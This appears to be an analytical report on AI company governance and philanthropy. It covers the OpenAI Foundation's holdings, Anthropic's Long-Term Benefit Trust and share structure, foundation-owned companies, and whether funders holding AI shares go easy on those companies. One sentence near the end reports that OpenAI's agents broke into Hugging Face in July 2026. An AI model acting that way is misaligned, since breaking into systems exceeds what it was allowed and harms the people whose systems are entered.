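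Selling shares would ease the conflict. If the Foundation sold half of its ordinary shares over several years at the end-of-2025 value, it would have about $70 billion in other investments. A 5% payout would fund $3.5 billion in grants a year, and a delay at OpenAI would cost the Foundation half as much. It would still hold all the Class N stock. Eyes on OpenAI also wants the Foundation to diversify because its assets could collapse if the AI boom ends.

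Diversifying the Foundation's holdings wouldn't fix the overlap between the boards, however. Nine directors would still have duties to a company that is trying to grow. Independent directors and a few full-time staff for the safety committee would probably do more to influence OpenAI's conduct than another $100 billion in shares, and they would cost almost nothing by comparison.

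## Have other charitable stakes and board seats changed AI companies?

There is little evidence that any other charitable stake or board seat has made an AI company do something its managers opposed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the strongest powers, since it can choose four of the company's seven directors, but employees may end up choosing one of those four. Danish companies owned by foundations show that charitable control can last for decades and work commercially, but the research on them doesn't show whether such control makes companies more careful.

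### A grant for a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy offered general support instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy wrote at the time that the case for the grant depended on the partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably gave Karnofsky better information than most outside directors get, but they made him a less independent check on OpenAI.

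While Karnofsky was on the board, until 2021, OpenAI adopted a charter with strong promises about safety, created its for-profit arm, took $1 billion from Microsoft and began selling access to its models. He may have strengthened the charter or improved the terms of the for-profit arm, but the public can't see how directors argued or voted. Several senior people who cared about safety, including both Amodeis, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, so if the seat was meant to reassure such people about OpenAI's direction, it wasn't enough to keep them.

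The seat's influence may also have shrunk as OpenAI found other money. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of what OpenAI received in donations over its first four years, but Microsoft's first investment was 33 times as large. A donor's threat not to renew a grant means little to a company with an investor like Microsoft.

Any delayed effect of the seat is hard to establish. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was among the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. But the grant had ended by then and she didn't represent the funder, so her vote is weak evidence of the grant's influence. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024, and his effect on the company is just as hard to trace.

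### Jaan Tallinn's investments

Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also tried to influence AI companies as an investor. He invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. He wanted to be heard by the people building AI, and hoped to take the place of investors who cared less about safety.

A donor can take another investor's place only if the company wants a fixed amount of money. If the company accepts both investments, or if a well-known early backer attracts others, the donor has helped it grow faster. Anthropic has since raised far more than $124 million, so Tallinn's money probably kept few other investors out.

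Google's purchase of DeepMind ended whatever influence its first shareholders had. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal.

In 2023 Tallinn told the news site Semafor that he thought his strategy had failed, and he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His later giving has favoured legal limits on AI. His verdict may be a little harsh, because nobody knows how Anthropic would have behaved with different early investors. Still, he was disappointed despite having better access than almost any other donor.

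### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic designed its trust to give the public's interests more weight in board decisions. Ordinary company law makes directors answer to shareholders, but many people AI could harm have no contract with its developer and can't bargain over the risks. In 2023, Anthropic said it expected trustees to concentrate on extreme events rather than intervene in everyday business, for example by making sure leaders checked new models for catastrophic risks before racing to release them.

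The trust has five seats. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. The company chose the first five, but trustees now consult the company and then choose their own successors for one-year terms.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped to draft the trust's legal design, which they explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but this one pursues a purpose, which matches Anthropic's mission. Trustees can ask the company for information and resources, though it may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

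The trust's control comes from a single share. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before listing its shares, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Main holders | Share of the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Public investors and the co-founders | Yes | At most 49.9% on most matters |
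| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% on most matters, including the directors whom the trust doesn't choose |
| **T** (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A few limited matters |
| **N** | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |

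The name "Class N" can mislead because OpenAI's Class N stock lets the Foundation appoint directors, while Anthropic's Class N shares have almost no voting rights.

### The people the trust has chosen

The trust appointed its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024. It added Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan in April 2026. The pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. All four are experienced executives, and none is an AI safety researcher.

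The trustees' expertise has shifted too. The first group included Christiano, who left in 2024 for a government job and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

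That criticism has some merit, because trustees who can't judge a technical argument may have to accept management's version of it. But they can ask the company for help, and some decisions need other skills. Bernanke, for example, is well placed to judge whether a company is ignoring a risk to the whole economy.

The trust has been slow to use its main power. Under a timetable published in 2024, it could have chosen three of the board's five directors from that November, but Anthropic didn't announce that trust appointees held a majority until April 2026. Kreps resigned the next month, and his seat was still empty in late October.

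The empty seat mattered because it left three trust appointees and three other directors. The chief executive could break a tie under the company's charter as it stood in early October, loops found. The trust therefore lacked a working majority for most of the time Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, when the company was settling who would control it. The trust could have gained a majority by filling the seat.

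### What the 2026 filing revealed

Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until it filed to go public. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust as opaque. The published terms limit the trust's power in several ways.

The trust has limited power over one of its four seats, which is held by a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat and let employees vote on it. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust can therefore act without this check on only three of the seven board seats, the same number that the co-founders' votes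 can fill.

In a serious dispute, control of the board could depend on employees, many of whom have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares. OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff would have a formal vote. Employees having this power may not be bad for safety, since trustees probably couldn't run the company against its staff's wishes anyway, and a vote would settle the matter more calmly than mass resignations. Employees might also side with the trust.

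A second limit is that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that it allowed this because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. The Harvard legal scholar Jesse Fried approves of this "kill switch". He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who fear removal will push the company in the direction they want but won't go too far.

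Gioino's headline is out of date because the article appeared before the filing revealed how many votes the co-founders would hold. Mowshowitz thinks the co-founders can now overrule the trust if employees agree. The main threat to the trustees therefore seems to come from inside the company rather than from Wall Street. The co-founders' special share lasts until the number of them in its holding company has been below three for 90 days. Each co-founder can keep a say over it even after giving away 98% of their own shares.

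Outsiders also have little chance of enforcing the trust's terms in court. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before suing and keep them throughout the case. Even if half of Anthropic's shares carried no votes, 10% of the rest would be worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, more than four times the Ford Foundation's endowment. The trustees, the company and the co-founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce the agreement, but the trust is supposed to restrain the last two.

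### Has the trust changed a decision?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling the gravest risks from its models, is a good test. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise that, regardless of what rivals did, it would slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz.

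Under the earlier policy, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, so the trustees should have had a chance to object. It's unclear what they advised. If they objected and the board went ahead, consultation is a weak power, but if they agreed, we can't tell from this case whether they would ever resist management. Their appointees weren't yet a majority of the board, so the trustees couldn't have counted on those votes to block the change.

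The current policy does give the trust one real veto. The chief executive and another company officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if Anthropic wants to proceed mainly because rivals' models already create similar dangers and its own would add little, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Any company in a race will find that argument tempting. The veto's value depends on who decides how heavily a report relies on the argument.

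There doesn't seem to be a public example of a trustee's open objection, the dismissal of a director over safety or a refusal to approve a risk report, any of which could be evidence of influence. But the trustees advise Anthropic's leaders privately, so they may have changed decisions without anyone outside knowing.

Anthropic has made some costly choices for safety. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei's examples include delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology questions strictly and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The trustees may have encouraged these choices, but cautious founders could have made them alone. The trust would matter much more if the founders left or became less cautious. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its record so far may be a poor guide to how much it will matter later.

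### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

The trust has control but no financial stake. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, but they are non-voting Class N shares, so they give it no control. Anthropic owns the fund outright, and Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, even if the subsidiary holds voting shares.

It is a little unclear whether stockholders have approved the fund. On 18 October Anthropic made the 5% commitment subject to their approval. Lichtenberg's account of the filing eight days later describes the shares as already in the fund, which suggests that stockholders had approved it. But on 13 November ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) still described the shares as a pledge.

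The fund could do a lot of good as a donor, but it can't act as a check on its owner. It probably wouldn't pay for lawsuits against Anthropic or for campaigns to restrict Anthropic's products. The fund's growth also depends on the company's success and the board's discretion. If Anthropic's value rose by half, from $1.5 trillion to $2.25 trillion, the extra 2% of shares that the board could then add would be worth $45 billion.

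Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to the "public good", according to *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (Associated Press, 2026). The total combines the company's new public benefit fund, shares that founders and employees have promised to give away, and the company's matching gifts. It measures planned giving rather than outside control. Even charities that already own Anthropic shares might not vote them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

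### Foundations as ordinary shareholders

Many foundations own shares in big technology companies through their endowments, which usually lets them vote on shareholder proposals. Proposals about AI have won substantial minorities:

- At Microsoft in December 2023, a proposal on AI and misinformation from the investment firm Arjuna Capital won about 21%.
- At Apple in February 2024, a request from the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, for a report on the company's use of AI won about 37%.
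- At Netflix in June 2024, a similar AFL-CIO proposal won about 43%.

None of the three proposals passed, and even a majority vote would normally have been only advisory. Large minorities can still worry directors, and a report on AI costs a company little. But unions and investment firms led these efforts, and it's hard to tell how foundations voted. US foundations list their investments, but not their votes, in their tax returns, and many own shares through funds whose managers vote for them.

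Foundations are also too small to win such votes alone. If every US foundation put 1% of its assets into Anthropic, together they would own $18 billion of shares, or 1.2% of the company, and probably hold about 1% of the votes. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold more than half of the votes, so outside shareholders can't win without their support. A foundation that wants to change an AI company's conduct would usually achieve more by funding the research and organising behind a shareholder proposal than by buying more shares.

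A lawsuit could be more useful. Delaware lets shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation sue if they think its directors have failed to balance profit with the public interest. They need only $2 million of stock, or 2% of the company if that is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November 2026. At that price, a foundation could qualify with about 22,500 Anthropic shares. Suing to enforce the trust agreement requires tens of billions of dollars of stock.

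Winning such a case would be difficult, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would have made it. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic also has wide leeway in how it measures public benefit. The law is better at protecting directors who want to put the public first than at forcing others to. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said that if Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors could have considered more than the price when Elon Musk made his high offer. Still, a case that survived its early stages might force a company to disclose documents, as Musk's lawsuit did at OpenAI.

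### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. Most of these foundations hold both a large financial stake and enough votes to choose the board, which makes them more like the OpenAI Foundation than Anthropic's trust.

The economist Steen Thomsen and three colleagues compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants companies to plan for the long term. But founders may be more likely to leave healthy companies to a foundation, so ownership may not explain all of the difference.

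Thomsen and the legal scholar Henry Hansmann also compared foundations, using data on 113 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured "managerial distance", or how far the foundation's structure separated its board from the running of the company. Companies whose foundations kept more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen think distance helps a foundation's board judge the company as an outside owner would.

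This finding is awkward for OpenAI, which defends having nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have more distance because they don't sit on the company's board. However, the research measured economic performance, and a foundation distant enough to demand higher profits won't necessarily demand more safety tests.

A recent dispute at Novo Nordisk shows the same problem. In 2025, after competitors gained ground in obesity drugs, the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the drug company's board about how quickly to change the board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. This is much clearer evidence of power than anything Anthropic's trust has done, but the foundation used its power for commercial reasons. The change also made the two boards less independent of each other.

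Denmark therefore offers good evidence that a charity can control a successful company for a long time, but less evidence about what happens when the charity has to slow the company down. Drug companies also face regulators who can refuse to approve a product, so their owners don't have to provide the main check on safety.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with power to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever couldn't easily remove the board's members, who chose their own successors. For two decades, any disagreements stayed mostly private.

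In 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent board announced that the company would not renew the licence of the business that sold its ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli business permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the independent board had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

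Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, call this pattern "Ben & Jerry's risk". They argue that people with power to protect a company's mission can hurt both investors and the mission. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the announcement. The dispute probably doesn't explain all of it, because investors also disliked Unilever's failed bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022.

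Fried sees the same pattern in the failed attempt to dismiss Altman. Gioino reports that only three companies have given such guardians power to override investors, with Anthropic as the third. That count appears to leave out foundations like Novo Nordisk's, which can outvote other shareholders but also own a large stake. Three cases are also too few to show that guardians usually fail. Their successes may be harder to find than their public fights, because a guardian who quietly persuades managers leaves little trace. The Ben & Jerry's board, for example, may have won many arguments before 2021.

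Ben & Jerry's is a fairly weak legal comparison for AI companies. Unilever, which owned it, could sign a deal without the independent board's approval. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a parent company that could do this, and their guardians choose directors of the main company. The practical comparison is stronger, because staff, investors and founders can all punish a board that surprises them. The case also shows why a guardian should check, before it acts, whether someone else can undo its decision.

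## Does depending on AI company shares change what funders support?

Nobody has shown that funders with Anthropic shares refuse to fund the company's critics, and some of their grantees have criticised it publicly. Still, the funders' finances make such bias a reasonable concern. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, won't say which nonprofit holds their Anthropic stake. The financial risk is easier to show, because a fund with most of its assets in one AI company may have to cut its grants if that company does badly.

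### Forecasts of giving from AI wealth

Anthropic's seven co-founders have made a promise, which isn't legally binding, to give away 80% of their shares. At the company's listing price in November 2026, that 80% was worth $112 billion. Employees may give a similar amount in total, including the company's matching gifts. Olson reports that about half of the staff take part in the matching programme and that early hires could get a 3:1 match. With that match, a $1 million gift of shares would bring charities $4 million.

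*The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) gives the best-known forecast of the total. Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls her method "napkin math". The table repeats her steps and then updates them.

| Step | Ransohoff's estimate, May 2026 | With figures from autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26% of $850 billion, or about $220 billion | About $200 billion |
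| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | 80% of a 13% holding in a $900 billion company, or about $90 billion | $112 billion |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the company's matches | About $60 billion | About $113 billion |
| Total | About $370 billion | About $425 billion |
| One year's giving at 10% | About $37 billion | About $43 billion |

The updated figure for employees is a rough inference. Anthropic counts about 20% of its shares, or $300 billion, as dedicated to the public good. Subtracting $75 billion for its Public Benefit Fund and $112 billion for the co-founders leaves $113 billion for employees. Ransohoff's forecast predates the fund, and the updated total also excludes it.

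The updated forecast depends most on the percentage that donors spend each year. It would fall to about $21 billion if both companies lost half their value or if donors spent 5% a year instead of 10%, and to about $6 billion if they spent 1.5%. Ransohoff chose 10% because foundations pay out 5% to 9% of their assets and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich objects that even wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. His rate isn't directly comparable because it seems to be a percentage of everything they own, not of money set aside for charity. But people still own the shares they have pledged, so the lower rate could apply for years.

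The OpenAI Foundation has the largest holding but has so far been the slowest to give, at a current pace of about $1 billion a year, or 0.5% of its holding. If it continued at that pace while everyone connected with Anthropic gave 10%, the total would be about $24 billion.

Other forecasts are higher but add little evidence. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave Smith (2026) a figure of about $40 billion a year in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but he used Ransohoff's 10% rate. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from CGD, a Washington think tank on global development, suggests $50 billion to $100 billion. Ransohoff herself gets close to $100 billion by doubling the companies' value and raising the spending rate to 15%.

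Reich points out that donors who believe AI will create abundance within ten or 20 years should want to give their money away before then. But most of these donors are young and busy, and he expects wealth advisers to steer them towards donor-advised funds, which could delay their grants.

Only part of the money will go to AI governance. Many of these donors care about global health or animal welfare, and one of the OpenAI Foundation's first priorities is curing diseases. In one published model of wealth from AI, about $6.8 billion a year goes to AI safety. That would still be almost four times what the 13 main safety funders expect to give in 2026. Much of it would come from people whose fortunes depend on the companies the grantees study.

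### Good Ventures and its Anthropic stake

Moskovitz and Tuna have been in this position longer than anyone else. Moskovitz served as a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board. The couple moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, but their spokesman declined to name it, according to *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a New York Times report reproduced by Jacobine (2026). According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), the stake was worth $500 million and the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

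Good Ventures Foundation, the couple's private foundation, is an obvious candidate for the holder of the shares. It has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes, and relies on Coefficient for much of its work. Its board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz and a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. But Good Ventures' *Governance* mentions "other entities that make grants and investments", and one of those could hold the shares instead.

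Tax filings don't yet show whether the foundation holds the stake. The latest one in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and shows $7.94 billion in assets. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that the foundation holds the stake and that its value had grown to more than $7.7 billion within about 16 months. The couple haven't confirmed this. Both the $500 million and the $7.7 billion are roughly 0.8% of Anthropic's valuation at the time, so Bass may have scaled up the earlier figure. A 0.8% stake would have been worth $12 billion at the listing price, though new shares issued in the meantime would reduce the stake somewhat. Longterm Wiki suggests that Moskovitz transferred only part of his stake and puts the whole at 0.8% to 2.5%, but its estimate is little more than a guess.

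If Good Ventures Foundation holds a $12 billion stake in Anthropic, and its other assets have changed little since 2024, the stake now makes up about 60% of its wealth. The 5% payout rule would then require the foundation to spend about $600 million a year for that stake alone. It paid out $377 million in total in the year to June 2024.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals with employees. Staff who investigate grants must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that could affect their work, and update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend telling the other approvers about a conflict, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. Staff also can't trade shares on a restricted list. The public summary doesn't mention investments held by Coefficient's funders, and Good Ventures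 doesn't seem to have published a policy of its own. A grantmaker with $50,000 of Anthropic shares would therefore face more formal checks than the billionaire couple funding the grant.

### Do funders go easy on Anthropic?

The couple no longer profits personally from the shares they gave to a nonprofit, but the nonprofit has more to give away if Anthropic does well. If a scandal cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, a $12 billion stake would lose $1.2 billion, more than Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined. A funder that thinks its grants save lives could sincerely see such a loss as a reason to avoid hurting the company.

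Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, she says Coefficient won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". According to the article, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) will probably also get little of the money from Anthropic's staff.

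Coefficient could have other reasons for turning PauseAI down. It may think protests don't work, or that demanding a complete halt makes milder rules harder to pass. Good Ventures has also dropped causes with no obvious connection to Anthropic, including several small fields it left in 2024 that accounted for less than 5% of its grants. A contributor to the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes*, discussing whether Good Ventures was closed to right-of-centre policy work, didn't object to the funder excluding such work but wanted it to be open about doing so. People could then look for other donors or earn money to fund the work themselves. The same argument for openness applies to pause campaigns.

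Moskovitz has taken a public position that could cost the nonprofit money. He told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He also joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, yet his fund supports legal limits on AI and recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI in 2025. These grants, more than any statement, suggest that a donor can profit from an AI company and still fund people who want to restrict it.

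When Smith asked about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Berger said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but didn't mention the shares.

Personal relationships may influence funders as much as shares do. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic, and he later led the rewriting of its safety policy. He has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Many grantmakers probably agree with him for reasons unrelated to money, so any effect of the shares is hard to isolate.

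A fairer test would check whether Coefficient rejects groups that focus on Anthropic more often than equally good groups that focus on OpenAI or Google. If it did, Elmore's accusation would be much more convincing. Nobody outside Coefficient has the list of rejected applications needed to run that test.

### Do grantees hold back criticism?

Groups that study Anthropic have very different rules about whose money they accept. According to Transformer:

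- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says it is usually stricter than this in practice and has turned donations down.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses money from companies that develop frontier AI and from their employees.
- Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI have no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

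Even the strict policies don't clearly cover money that reaches a group indirectly. Tarbell would turn away a $1,000 gift from an Anthropic engineer, but it gets most of its funding from Coefficient.

Some funded groups do criticise Anthropic. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Besides its article on the employees' billions, Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that a $20 million political gift would do less for candidates than people had assumed. In *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, it also criticised safety groups for hiding their donors. Encode, which receives money from Tallinn's fund, employs the lawyer who publicly attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill. Asterisk, another Coefficient grantee, hosted Reich as he criticised large-scale philanthropy in front of Coefficient's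 chief executive.

These examples show that grantees can speak out and keep their funding, at least for a while, but they can't show how often a group softened a report or decided not to write one. Most come from journalists and campaigners, who need to criticise companies to be taken seriously. A testing group has more to lose because it also needs Anthropic's cooperation. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how METR found a wider range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, but still depends on companies to let it test unreleased models. Replacing a donor wouldn't remove the pressure this creates.

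Researchers could learn more from an anonymous survey of staff than from published articles. They might ask whether respondents had ever dropped a criticism of an AI company and, if so, whether they were worried about a donor, access to models or a future job.

Grantees can lose credibility even if they never censor themselves. Transformer quoted a forum commenter who warned that opponents could portray such groups as a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. Bass made a similar accusation in September 2026, when he called METR part of an "Anthropic Network" and asked Congress to investigate. METR's donation policy contradicts his claim that it was on Anthropic's payroll, but his broader point about the source of the money is harder to dismiss while the couple keep the nonprofit's name secret.

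### What happens when the share price falls?

Stan calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The fear is that a serious accident would create urgent work for investigators while wiping out much of the wealth that funds them.

Suppose a fund has $10 billion, holds 60% of it in one AI company's shares and spends 5% of its assets each year. It has already promised $300 million of this year's budget to existing grantees. The last column assumes its other investments also fall by 20%, as they might if an AI crash spread through the stock market.

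| | Before the fall | The AI company's shares halve | The shares halve and other investments fall by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's shares | $6 billion | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Other investments | $4 billion | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Total assets | $10 billion | $7 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Grants at 5% | $500 million | $350 million | $310 million |
| Already promised | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
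| Left for new grants | $200 million | $50 million | $10 million |

The total budget falls by 30% in the middle column, but the money for new grants falls by 75%. A new group formed to investigate the accident would suffer most. The fund could avoid these cuts by spending 7.1% of its remaining assets for a year, which would keep its grants at $500 million. The law would allow this because the 5% rule is only a minimum.

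Good Ventures has been through something similar. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, whose shares lost 64% of their value in 2022. The foundation's payouts barely changed, from $344 million in the year to June 2022 to $338 million in the next. It also received $1.9 billion in contributions in the second year, presumably from the couple, which would have made it much easier to keep paying. The filings may miss changes at the couple's other entities, but they suggest that a living donor with money elsewhere can protect grantees from a crash. Anthropic employees with nearly all their wealth in one company would find this much harder.

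The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is a more worrying precedent. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised large grants to AI safety groups, and some of them lost money they were counting on or had to return what they had received. But the cause was fraud, and courts would not have that reason to reclaim gifts of Anthropic shares if the price merely fell.

AI companies' share prices don't always fall after an accident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI work the next month, and Anthropic listed at a record valuation in November. Shares may rise while companies are racing to release new models, which would give funders more to spend on scrutiny. The money would be least reliable if an accident convinced investors that AI was a bad business or led to strict new rules.

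### Remedies

Selling shares early does the most to protect budgets. If the fund in the example had reduced its holding from 60% to 20% before the price halved, its total assets would have fallen by 10% instead of 30%. It would also have had less reason to protect the company. US tax law doesn't discourage this. According to UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress’ Ire*, a donor who gives shares avoids tax on the gain and can deduct their full market value. The charity can then sell them with little or no tax.

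Funders who sell early may miss enormous gains. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, about a quarter of its value at listing nine months later. FTX's managers sold its Anthropic stake, which had cost $500 million, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. The stake would have been worth many times more by late 2026. A fund could compromise by selling a fixed fraction of its shares every three months. Publishing the timetable would also protect a well-connected donor from suspicion of having sold because they knew bad news was coming.

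Disclosure is the easiest option. Moskovitz and Tuna could name the nonprofit, publish the size of its stake and say whether it plans to sell. Coefficient could extend its conflict policy to cover its main funders' investments. Transformer already discloses its own funding in relevant articles, and other grantees could do the same in reports on Anthropic. However, readers may distrust careful work because of who paid for it, and disclosure would not help a group whose budget has just fallen.

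Multi-year grants help with self-censorship as well as falling budgets, because a group with three years of money can publish an awkward finding without immediately fearing the loss of its funding. But the table shows that these grants can leave less money for new groups when budgets fall. If the fund had promised $400 million instead of $300 million, it couldn't keep those promises after a 50% fall without spending more than 5% of its assets, and it would have nothing left for new groups. The fund could avoid much of this problem by setting aside the money in cash or government bonds when it makes each grant.

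A cap on any one donor's share of a budget could shrink the groups it is meant to protect. Tarbell has received about $26 million since 2022, of which roughly $2.9 million came from donors other than Coefficient. If Tarbell had limited each donor to half its budget and found no new donors, it would have had less than $6 million. A cap that tightens over several years would give grantees time to look for other donors, but it would achieve little if those donors were Anthropic employees or early investors, because their wealth would fall at the same time as the main donor's.

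Money from funders with no stake is therefore the most useful remedy for work that focuses on Anthropic itself, although few large funders are completely independent. The Omidyar Network has an Anthropic stake, and many endowments hold shares in other AI companies. But an endowment with 1% of its assets in Anthropic depends far less on the company than one with 60%. Humanity AI's members could also support a group smaller than Redwood Research to investigate Anthropic without giving up most of their other work, because the $36 million grant that supports Redwood is about a third of what they have pledged to spend each year.
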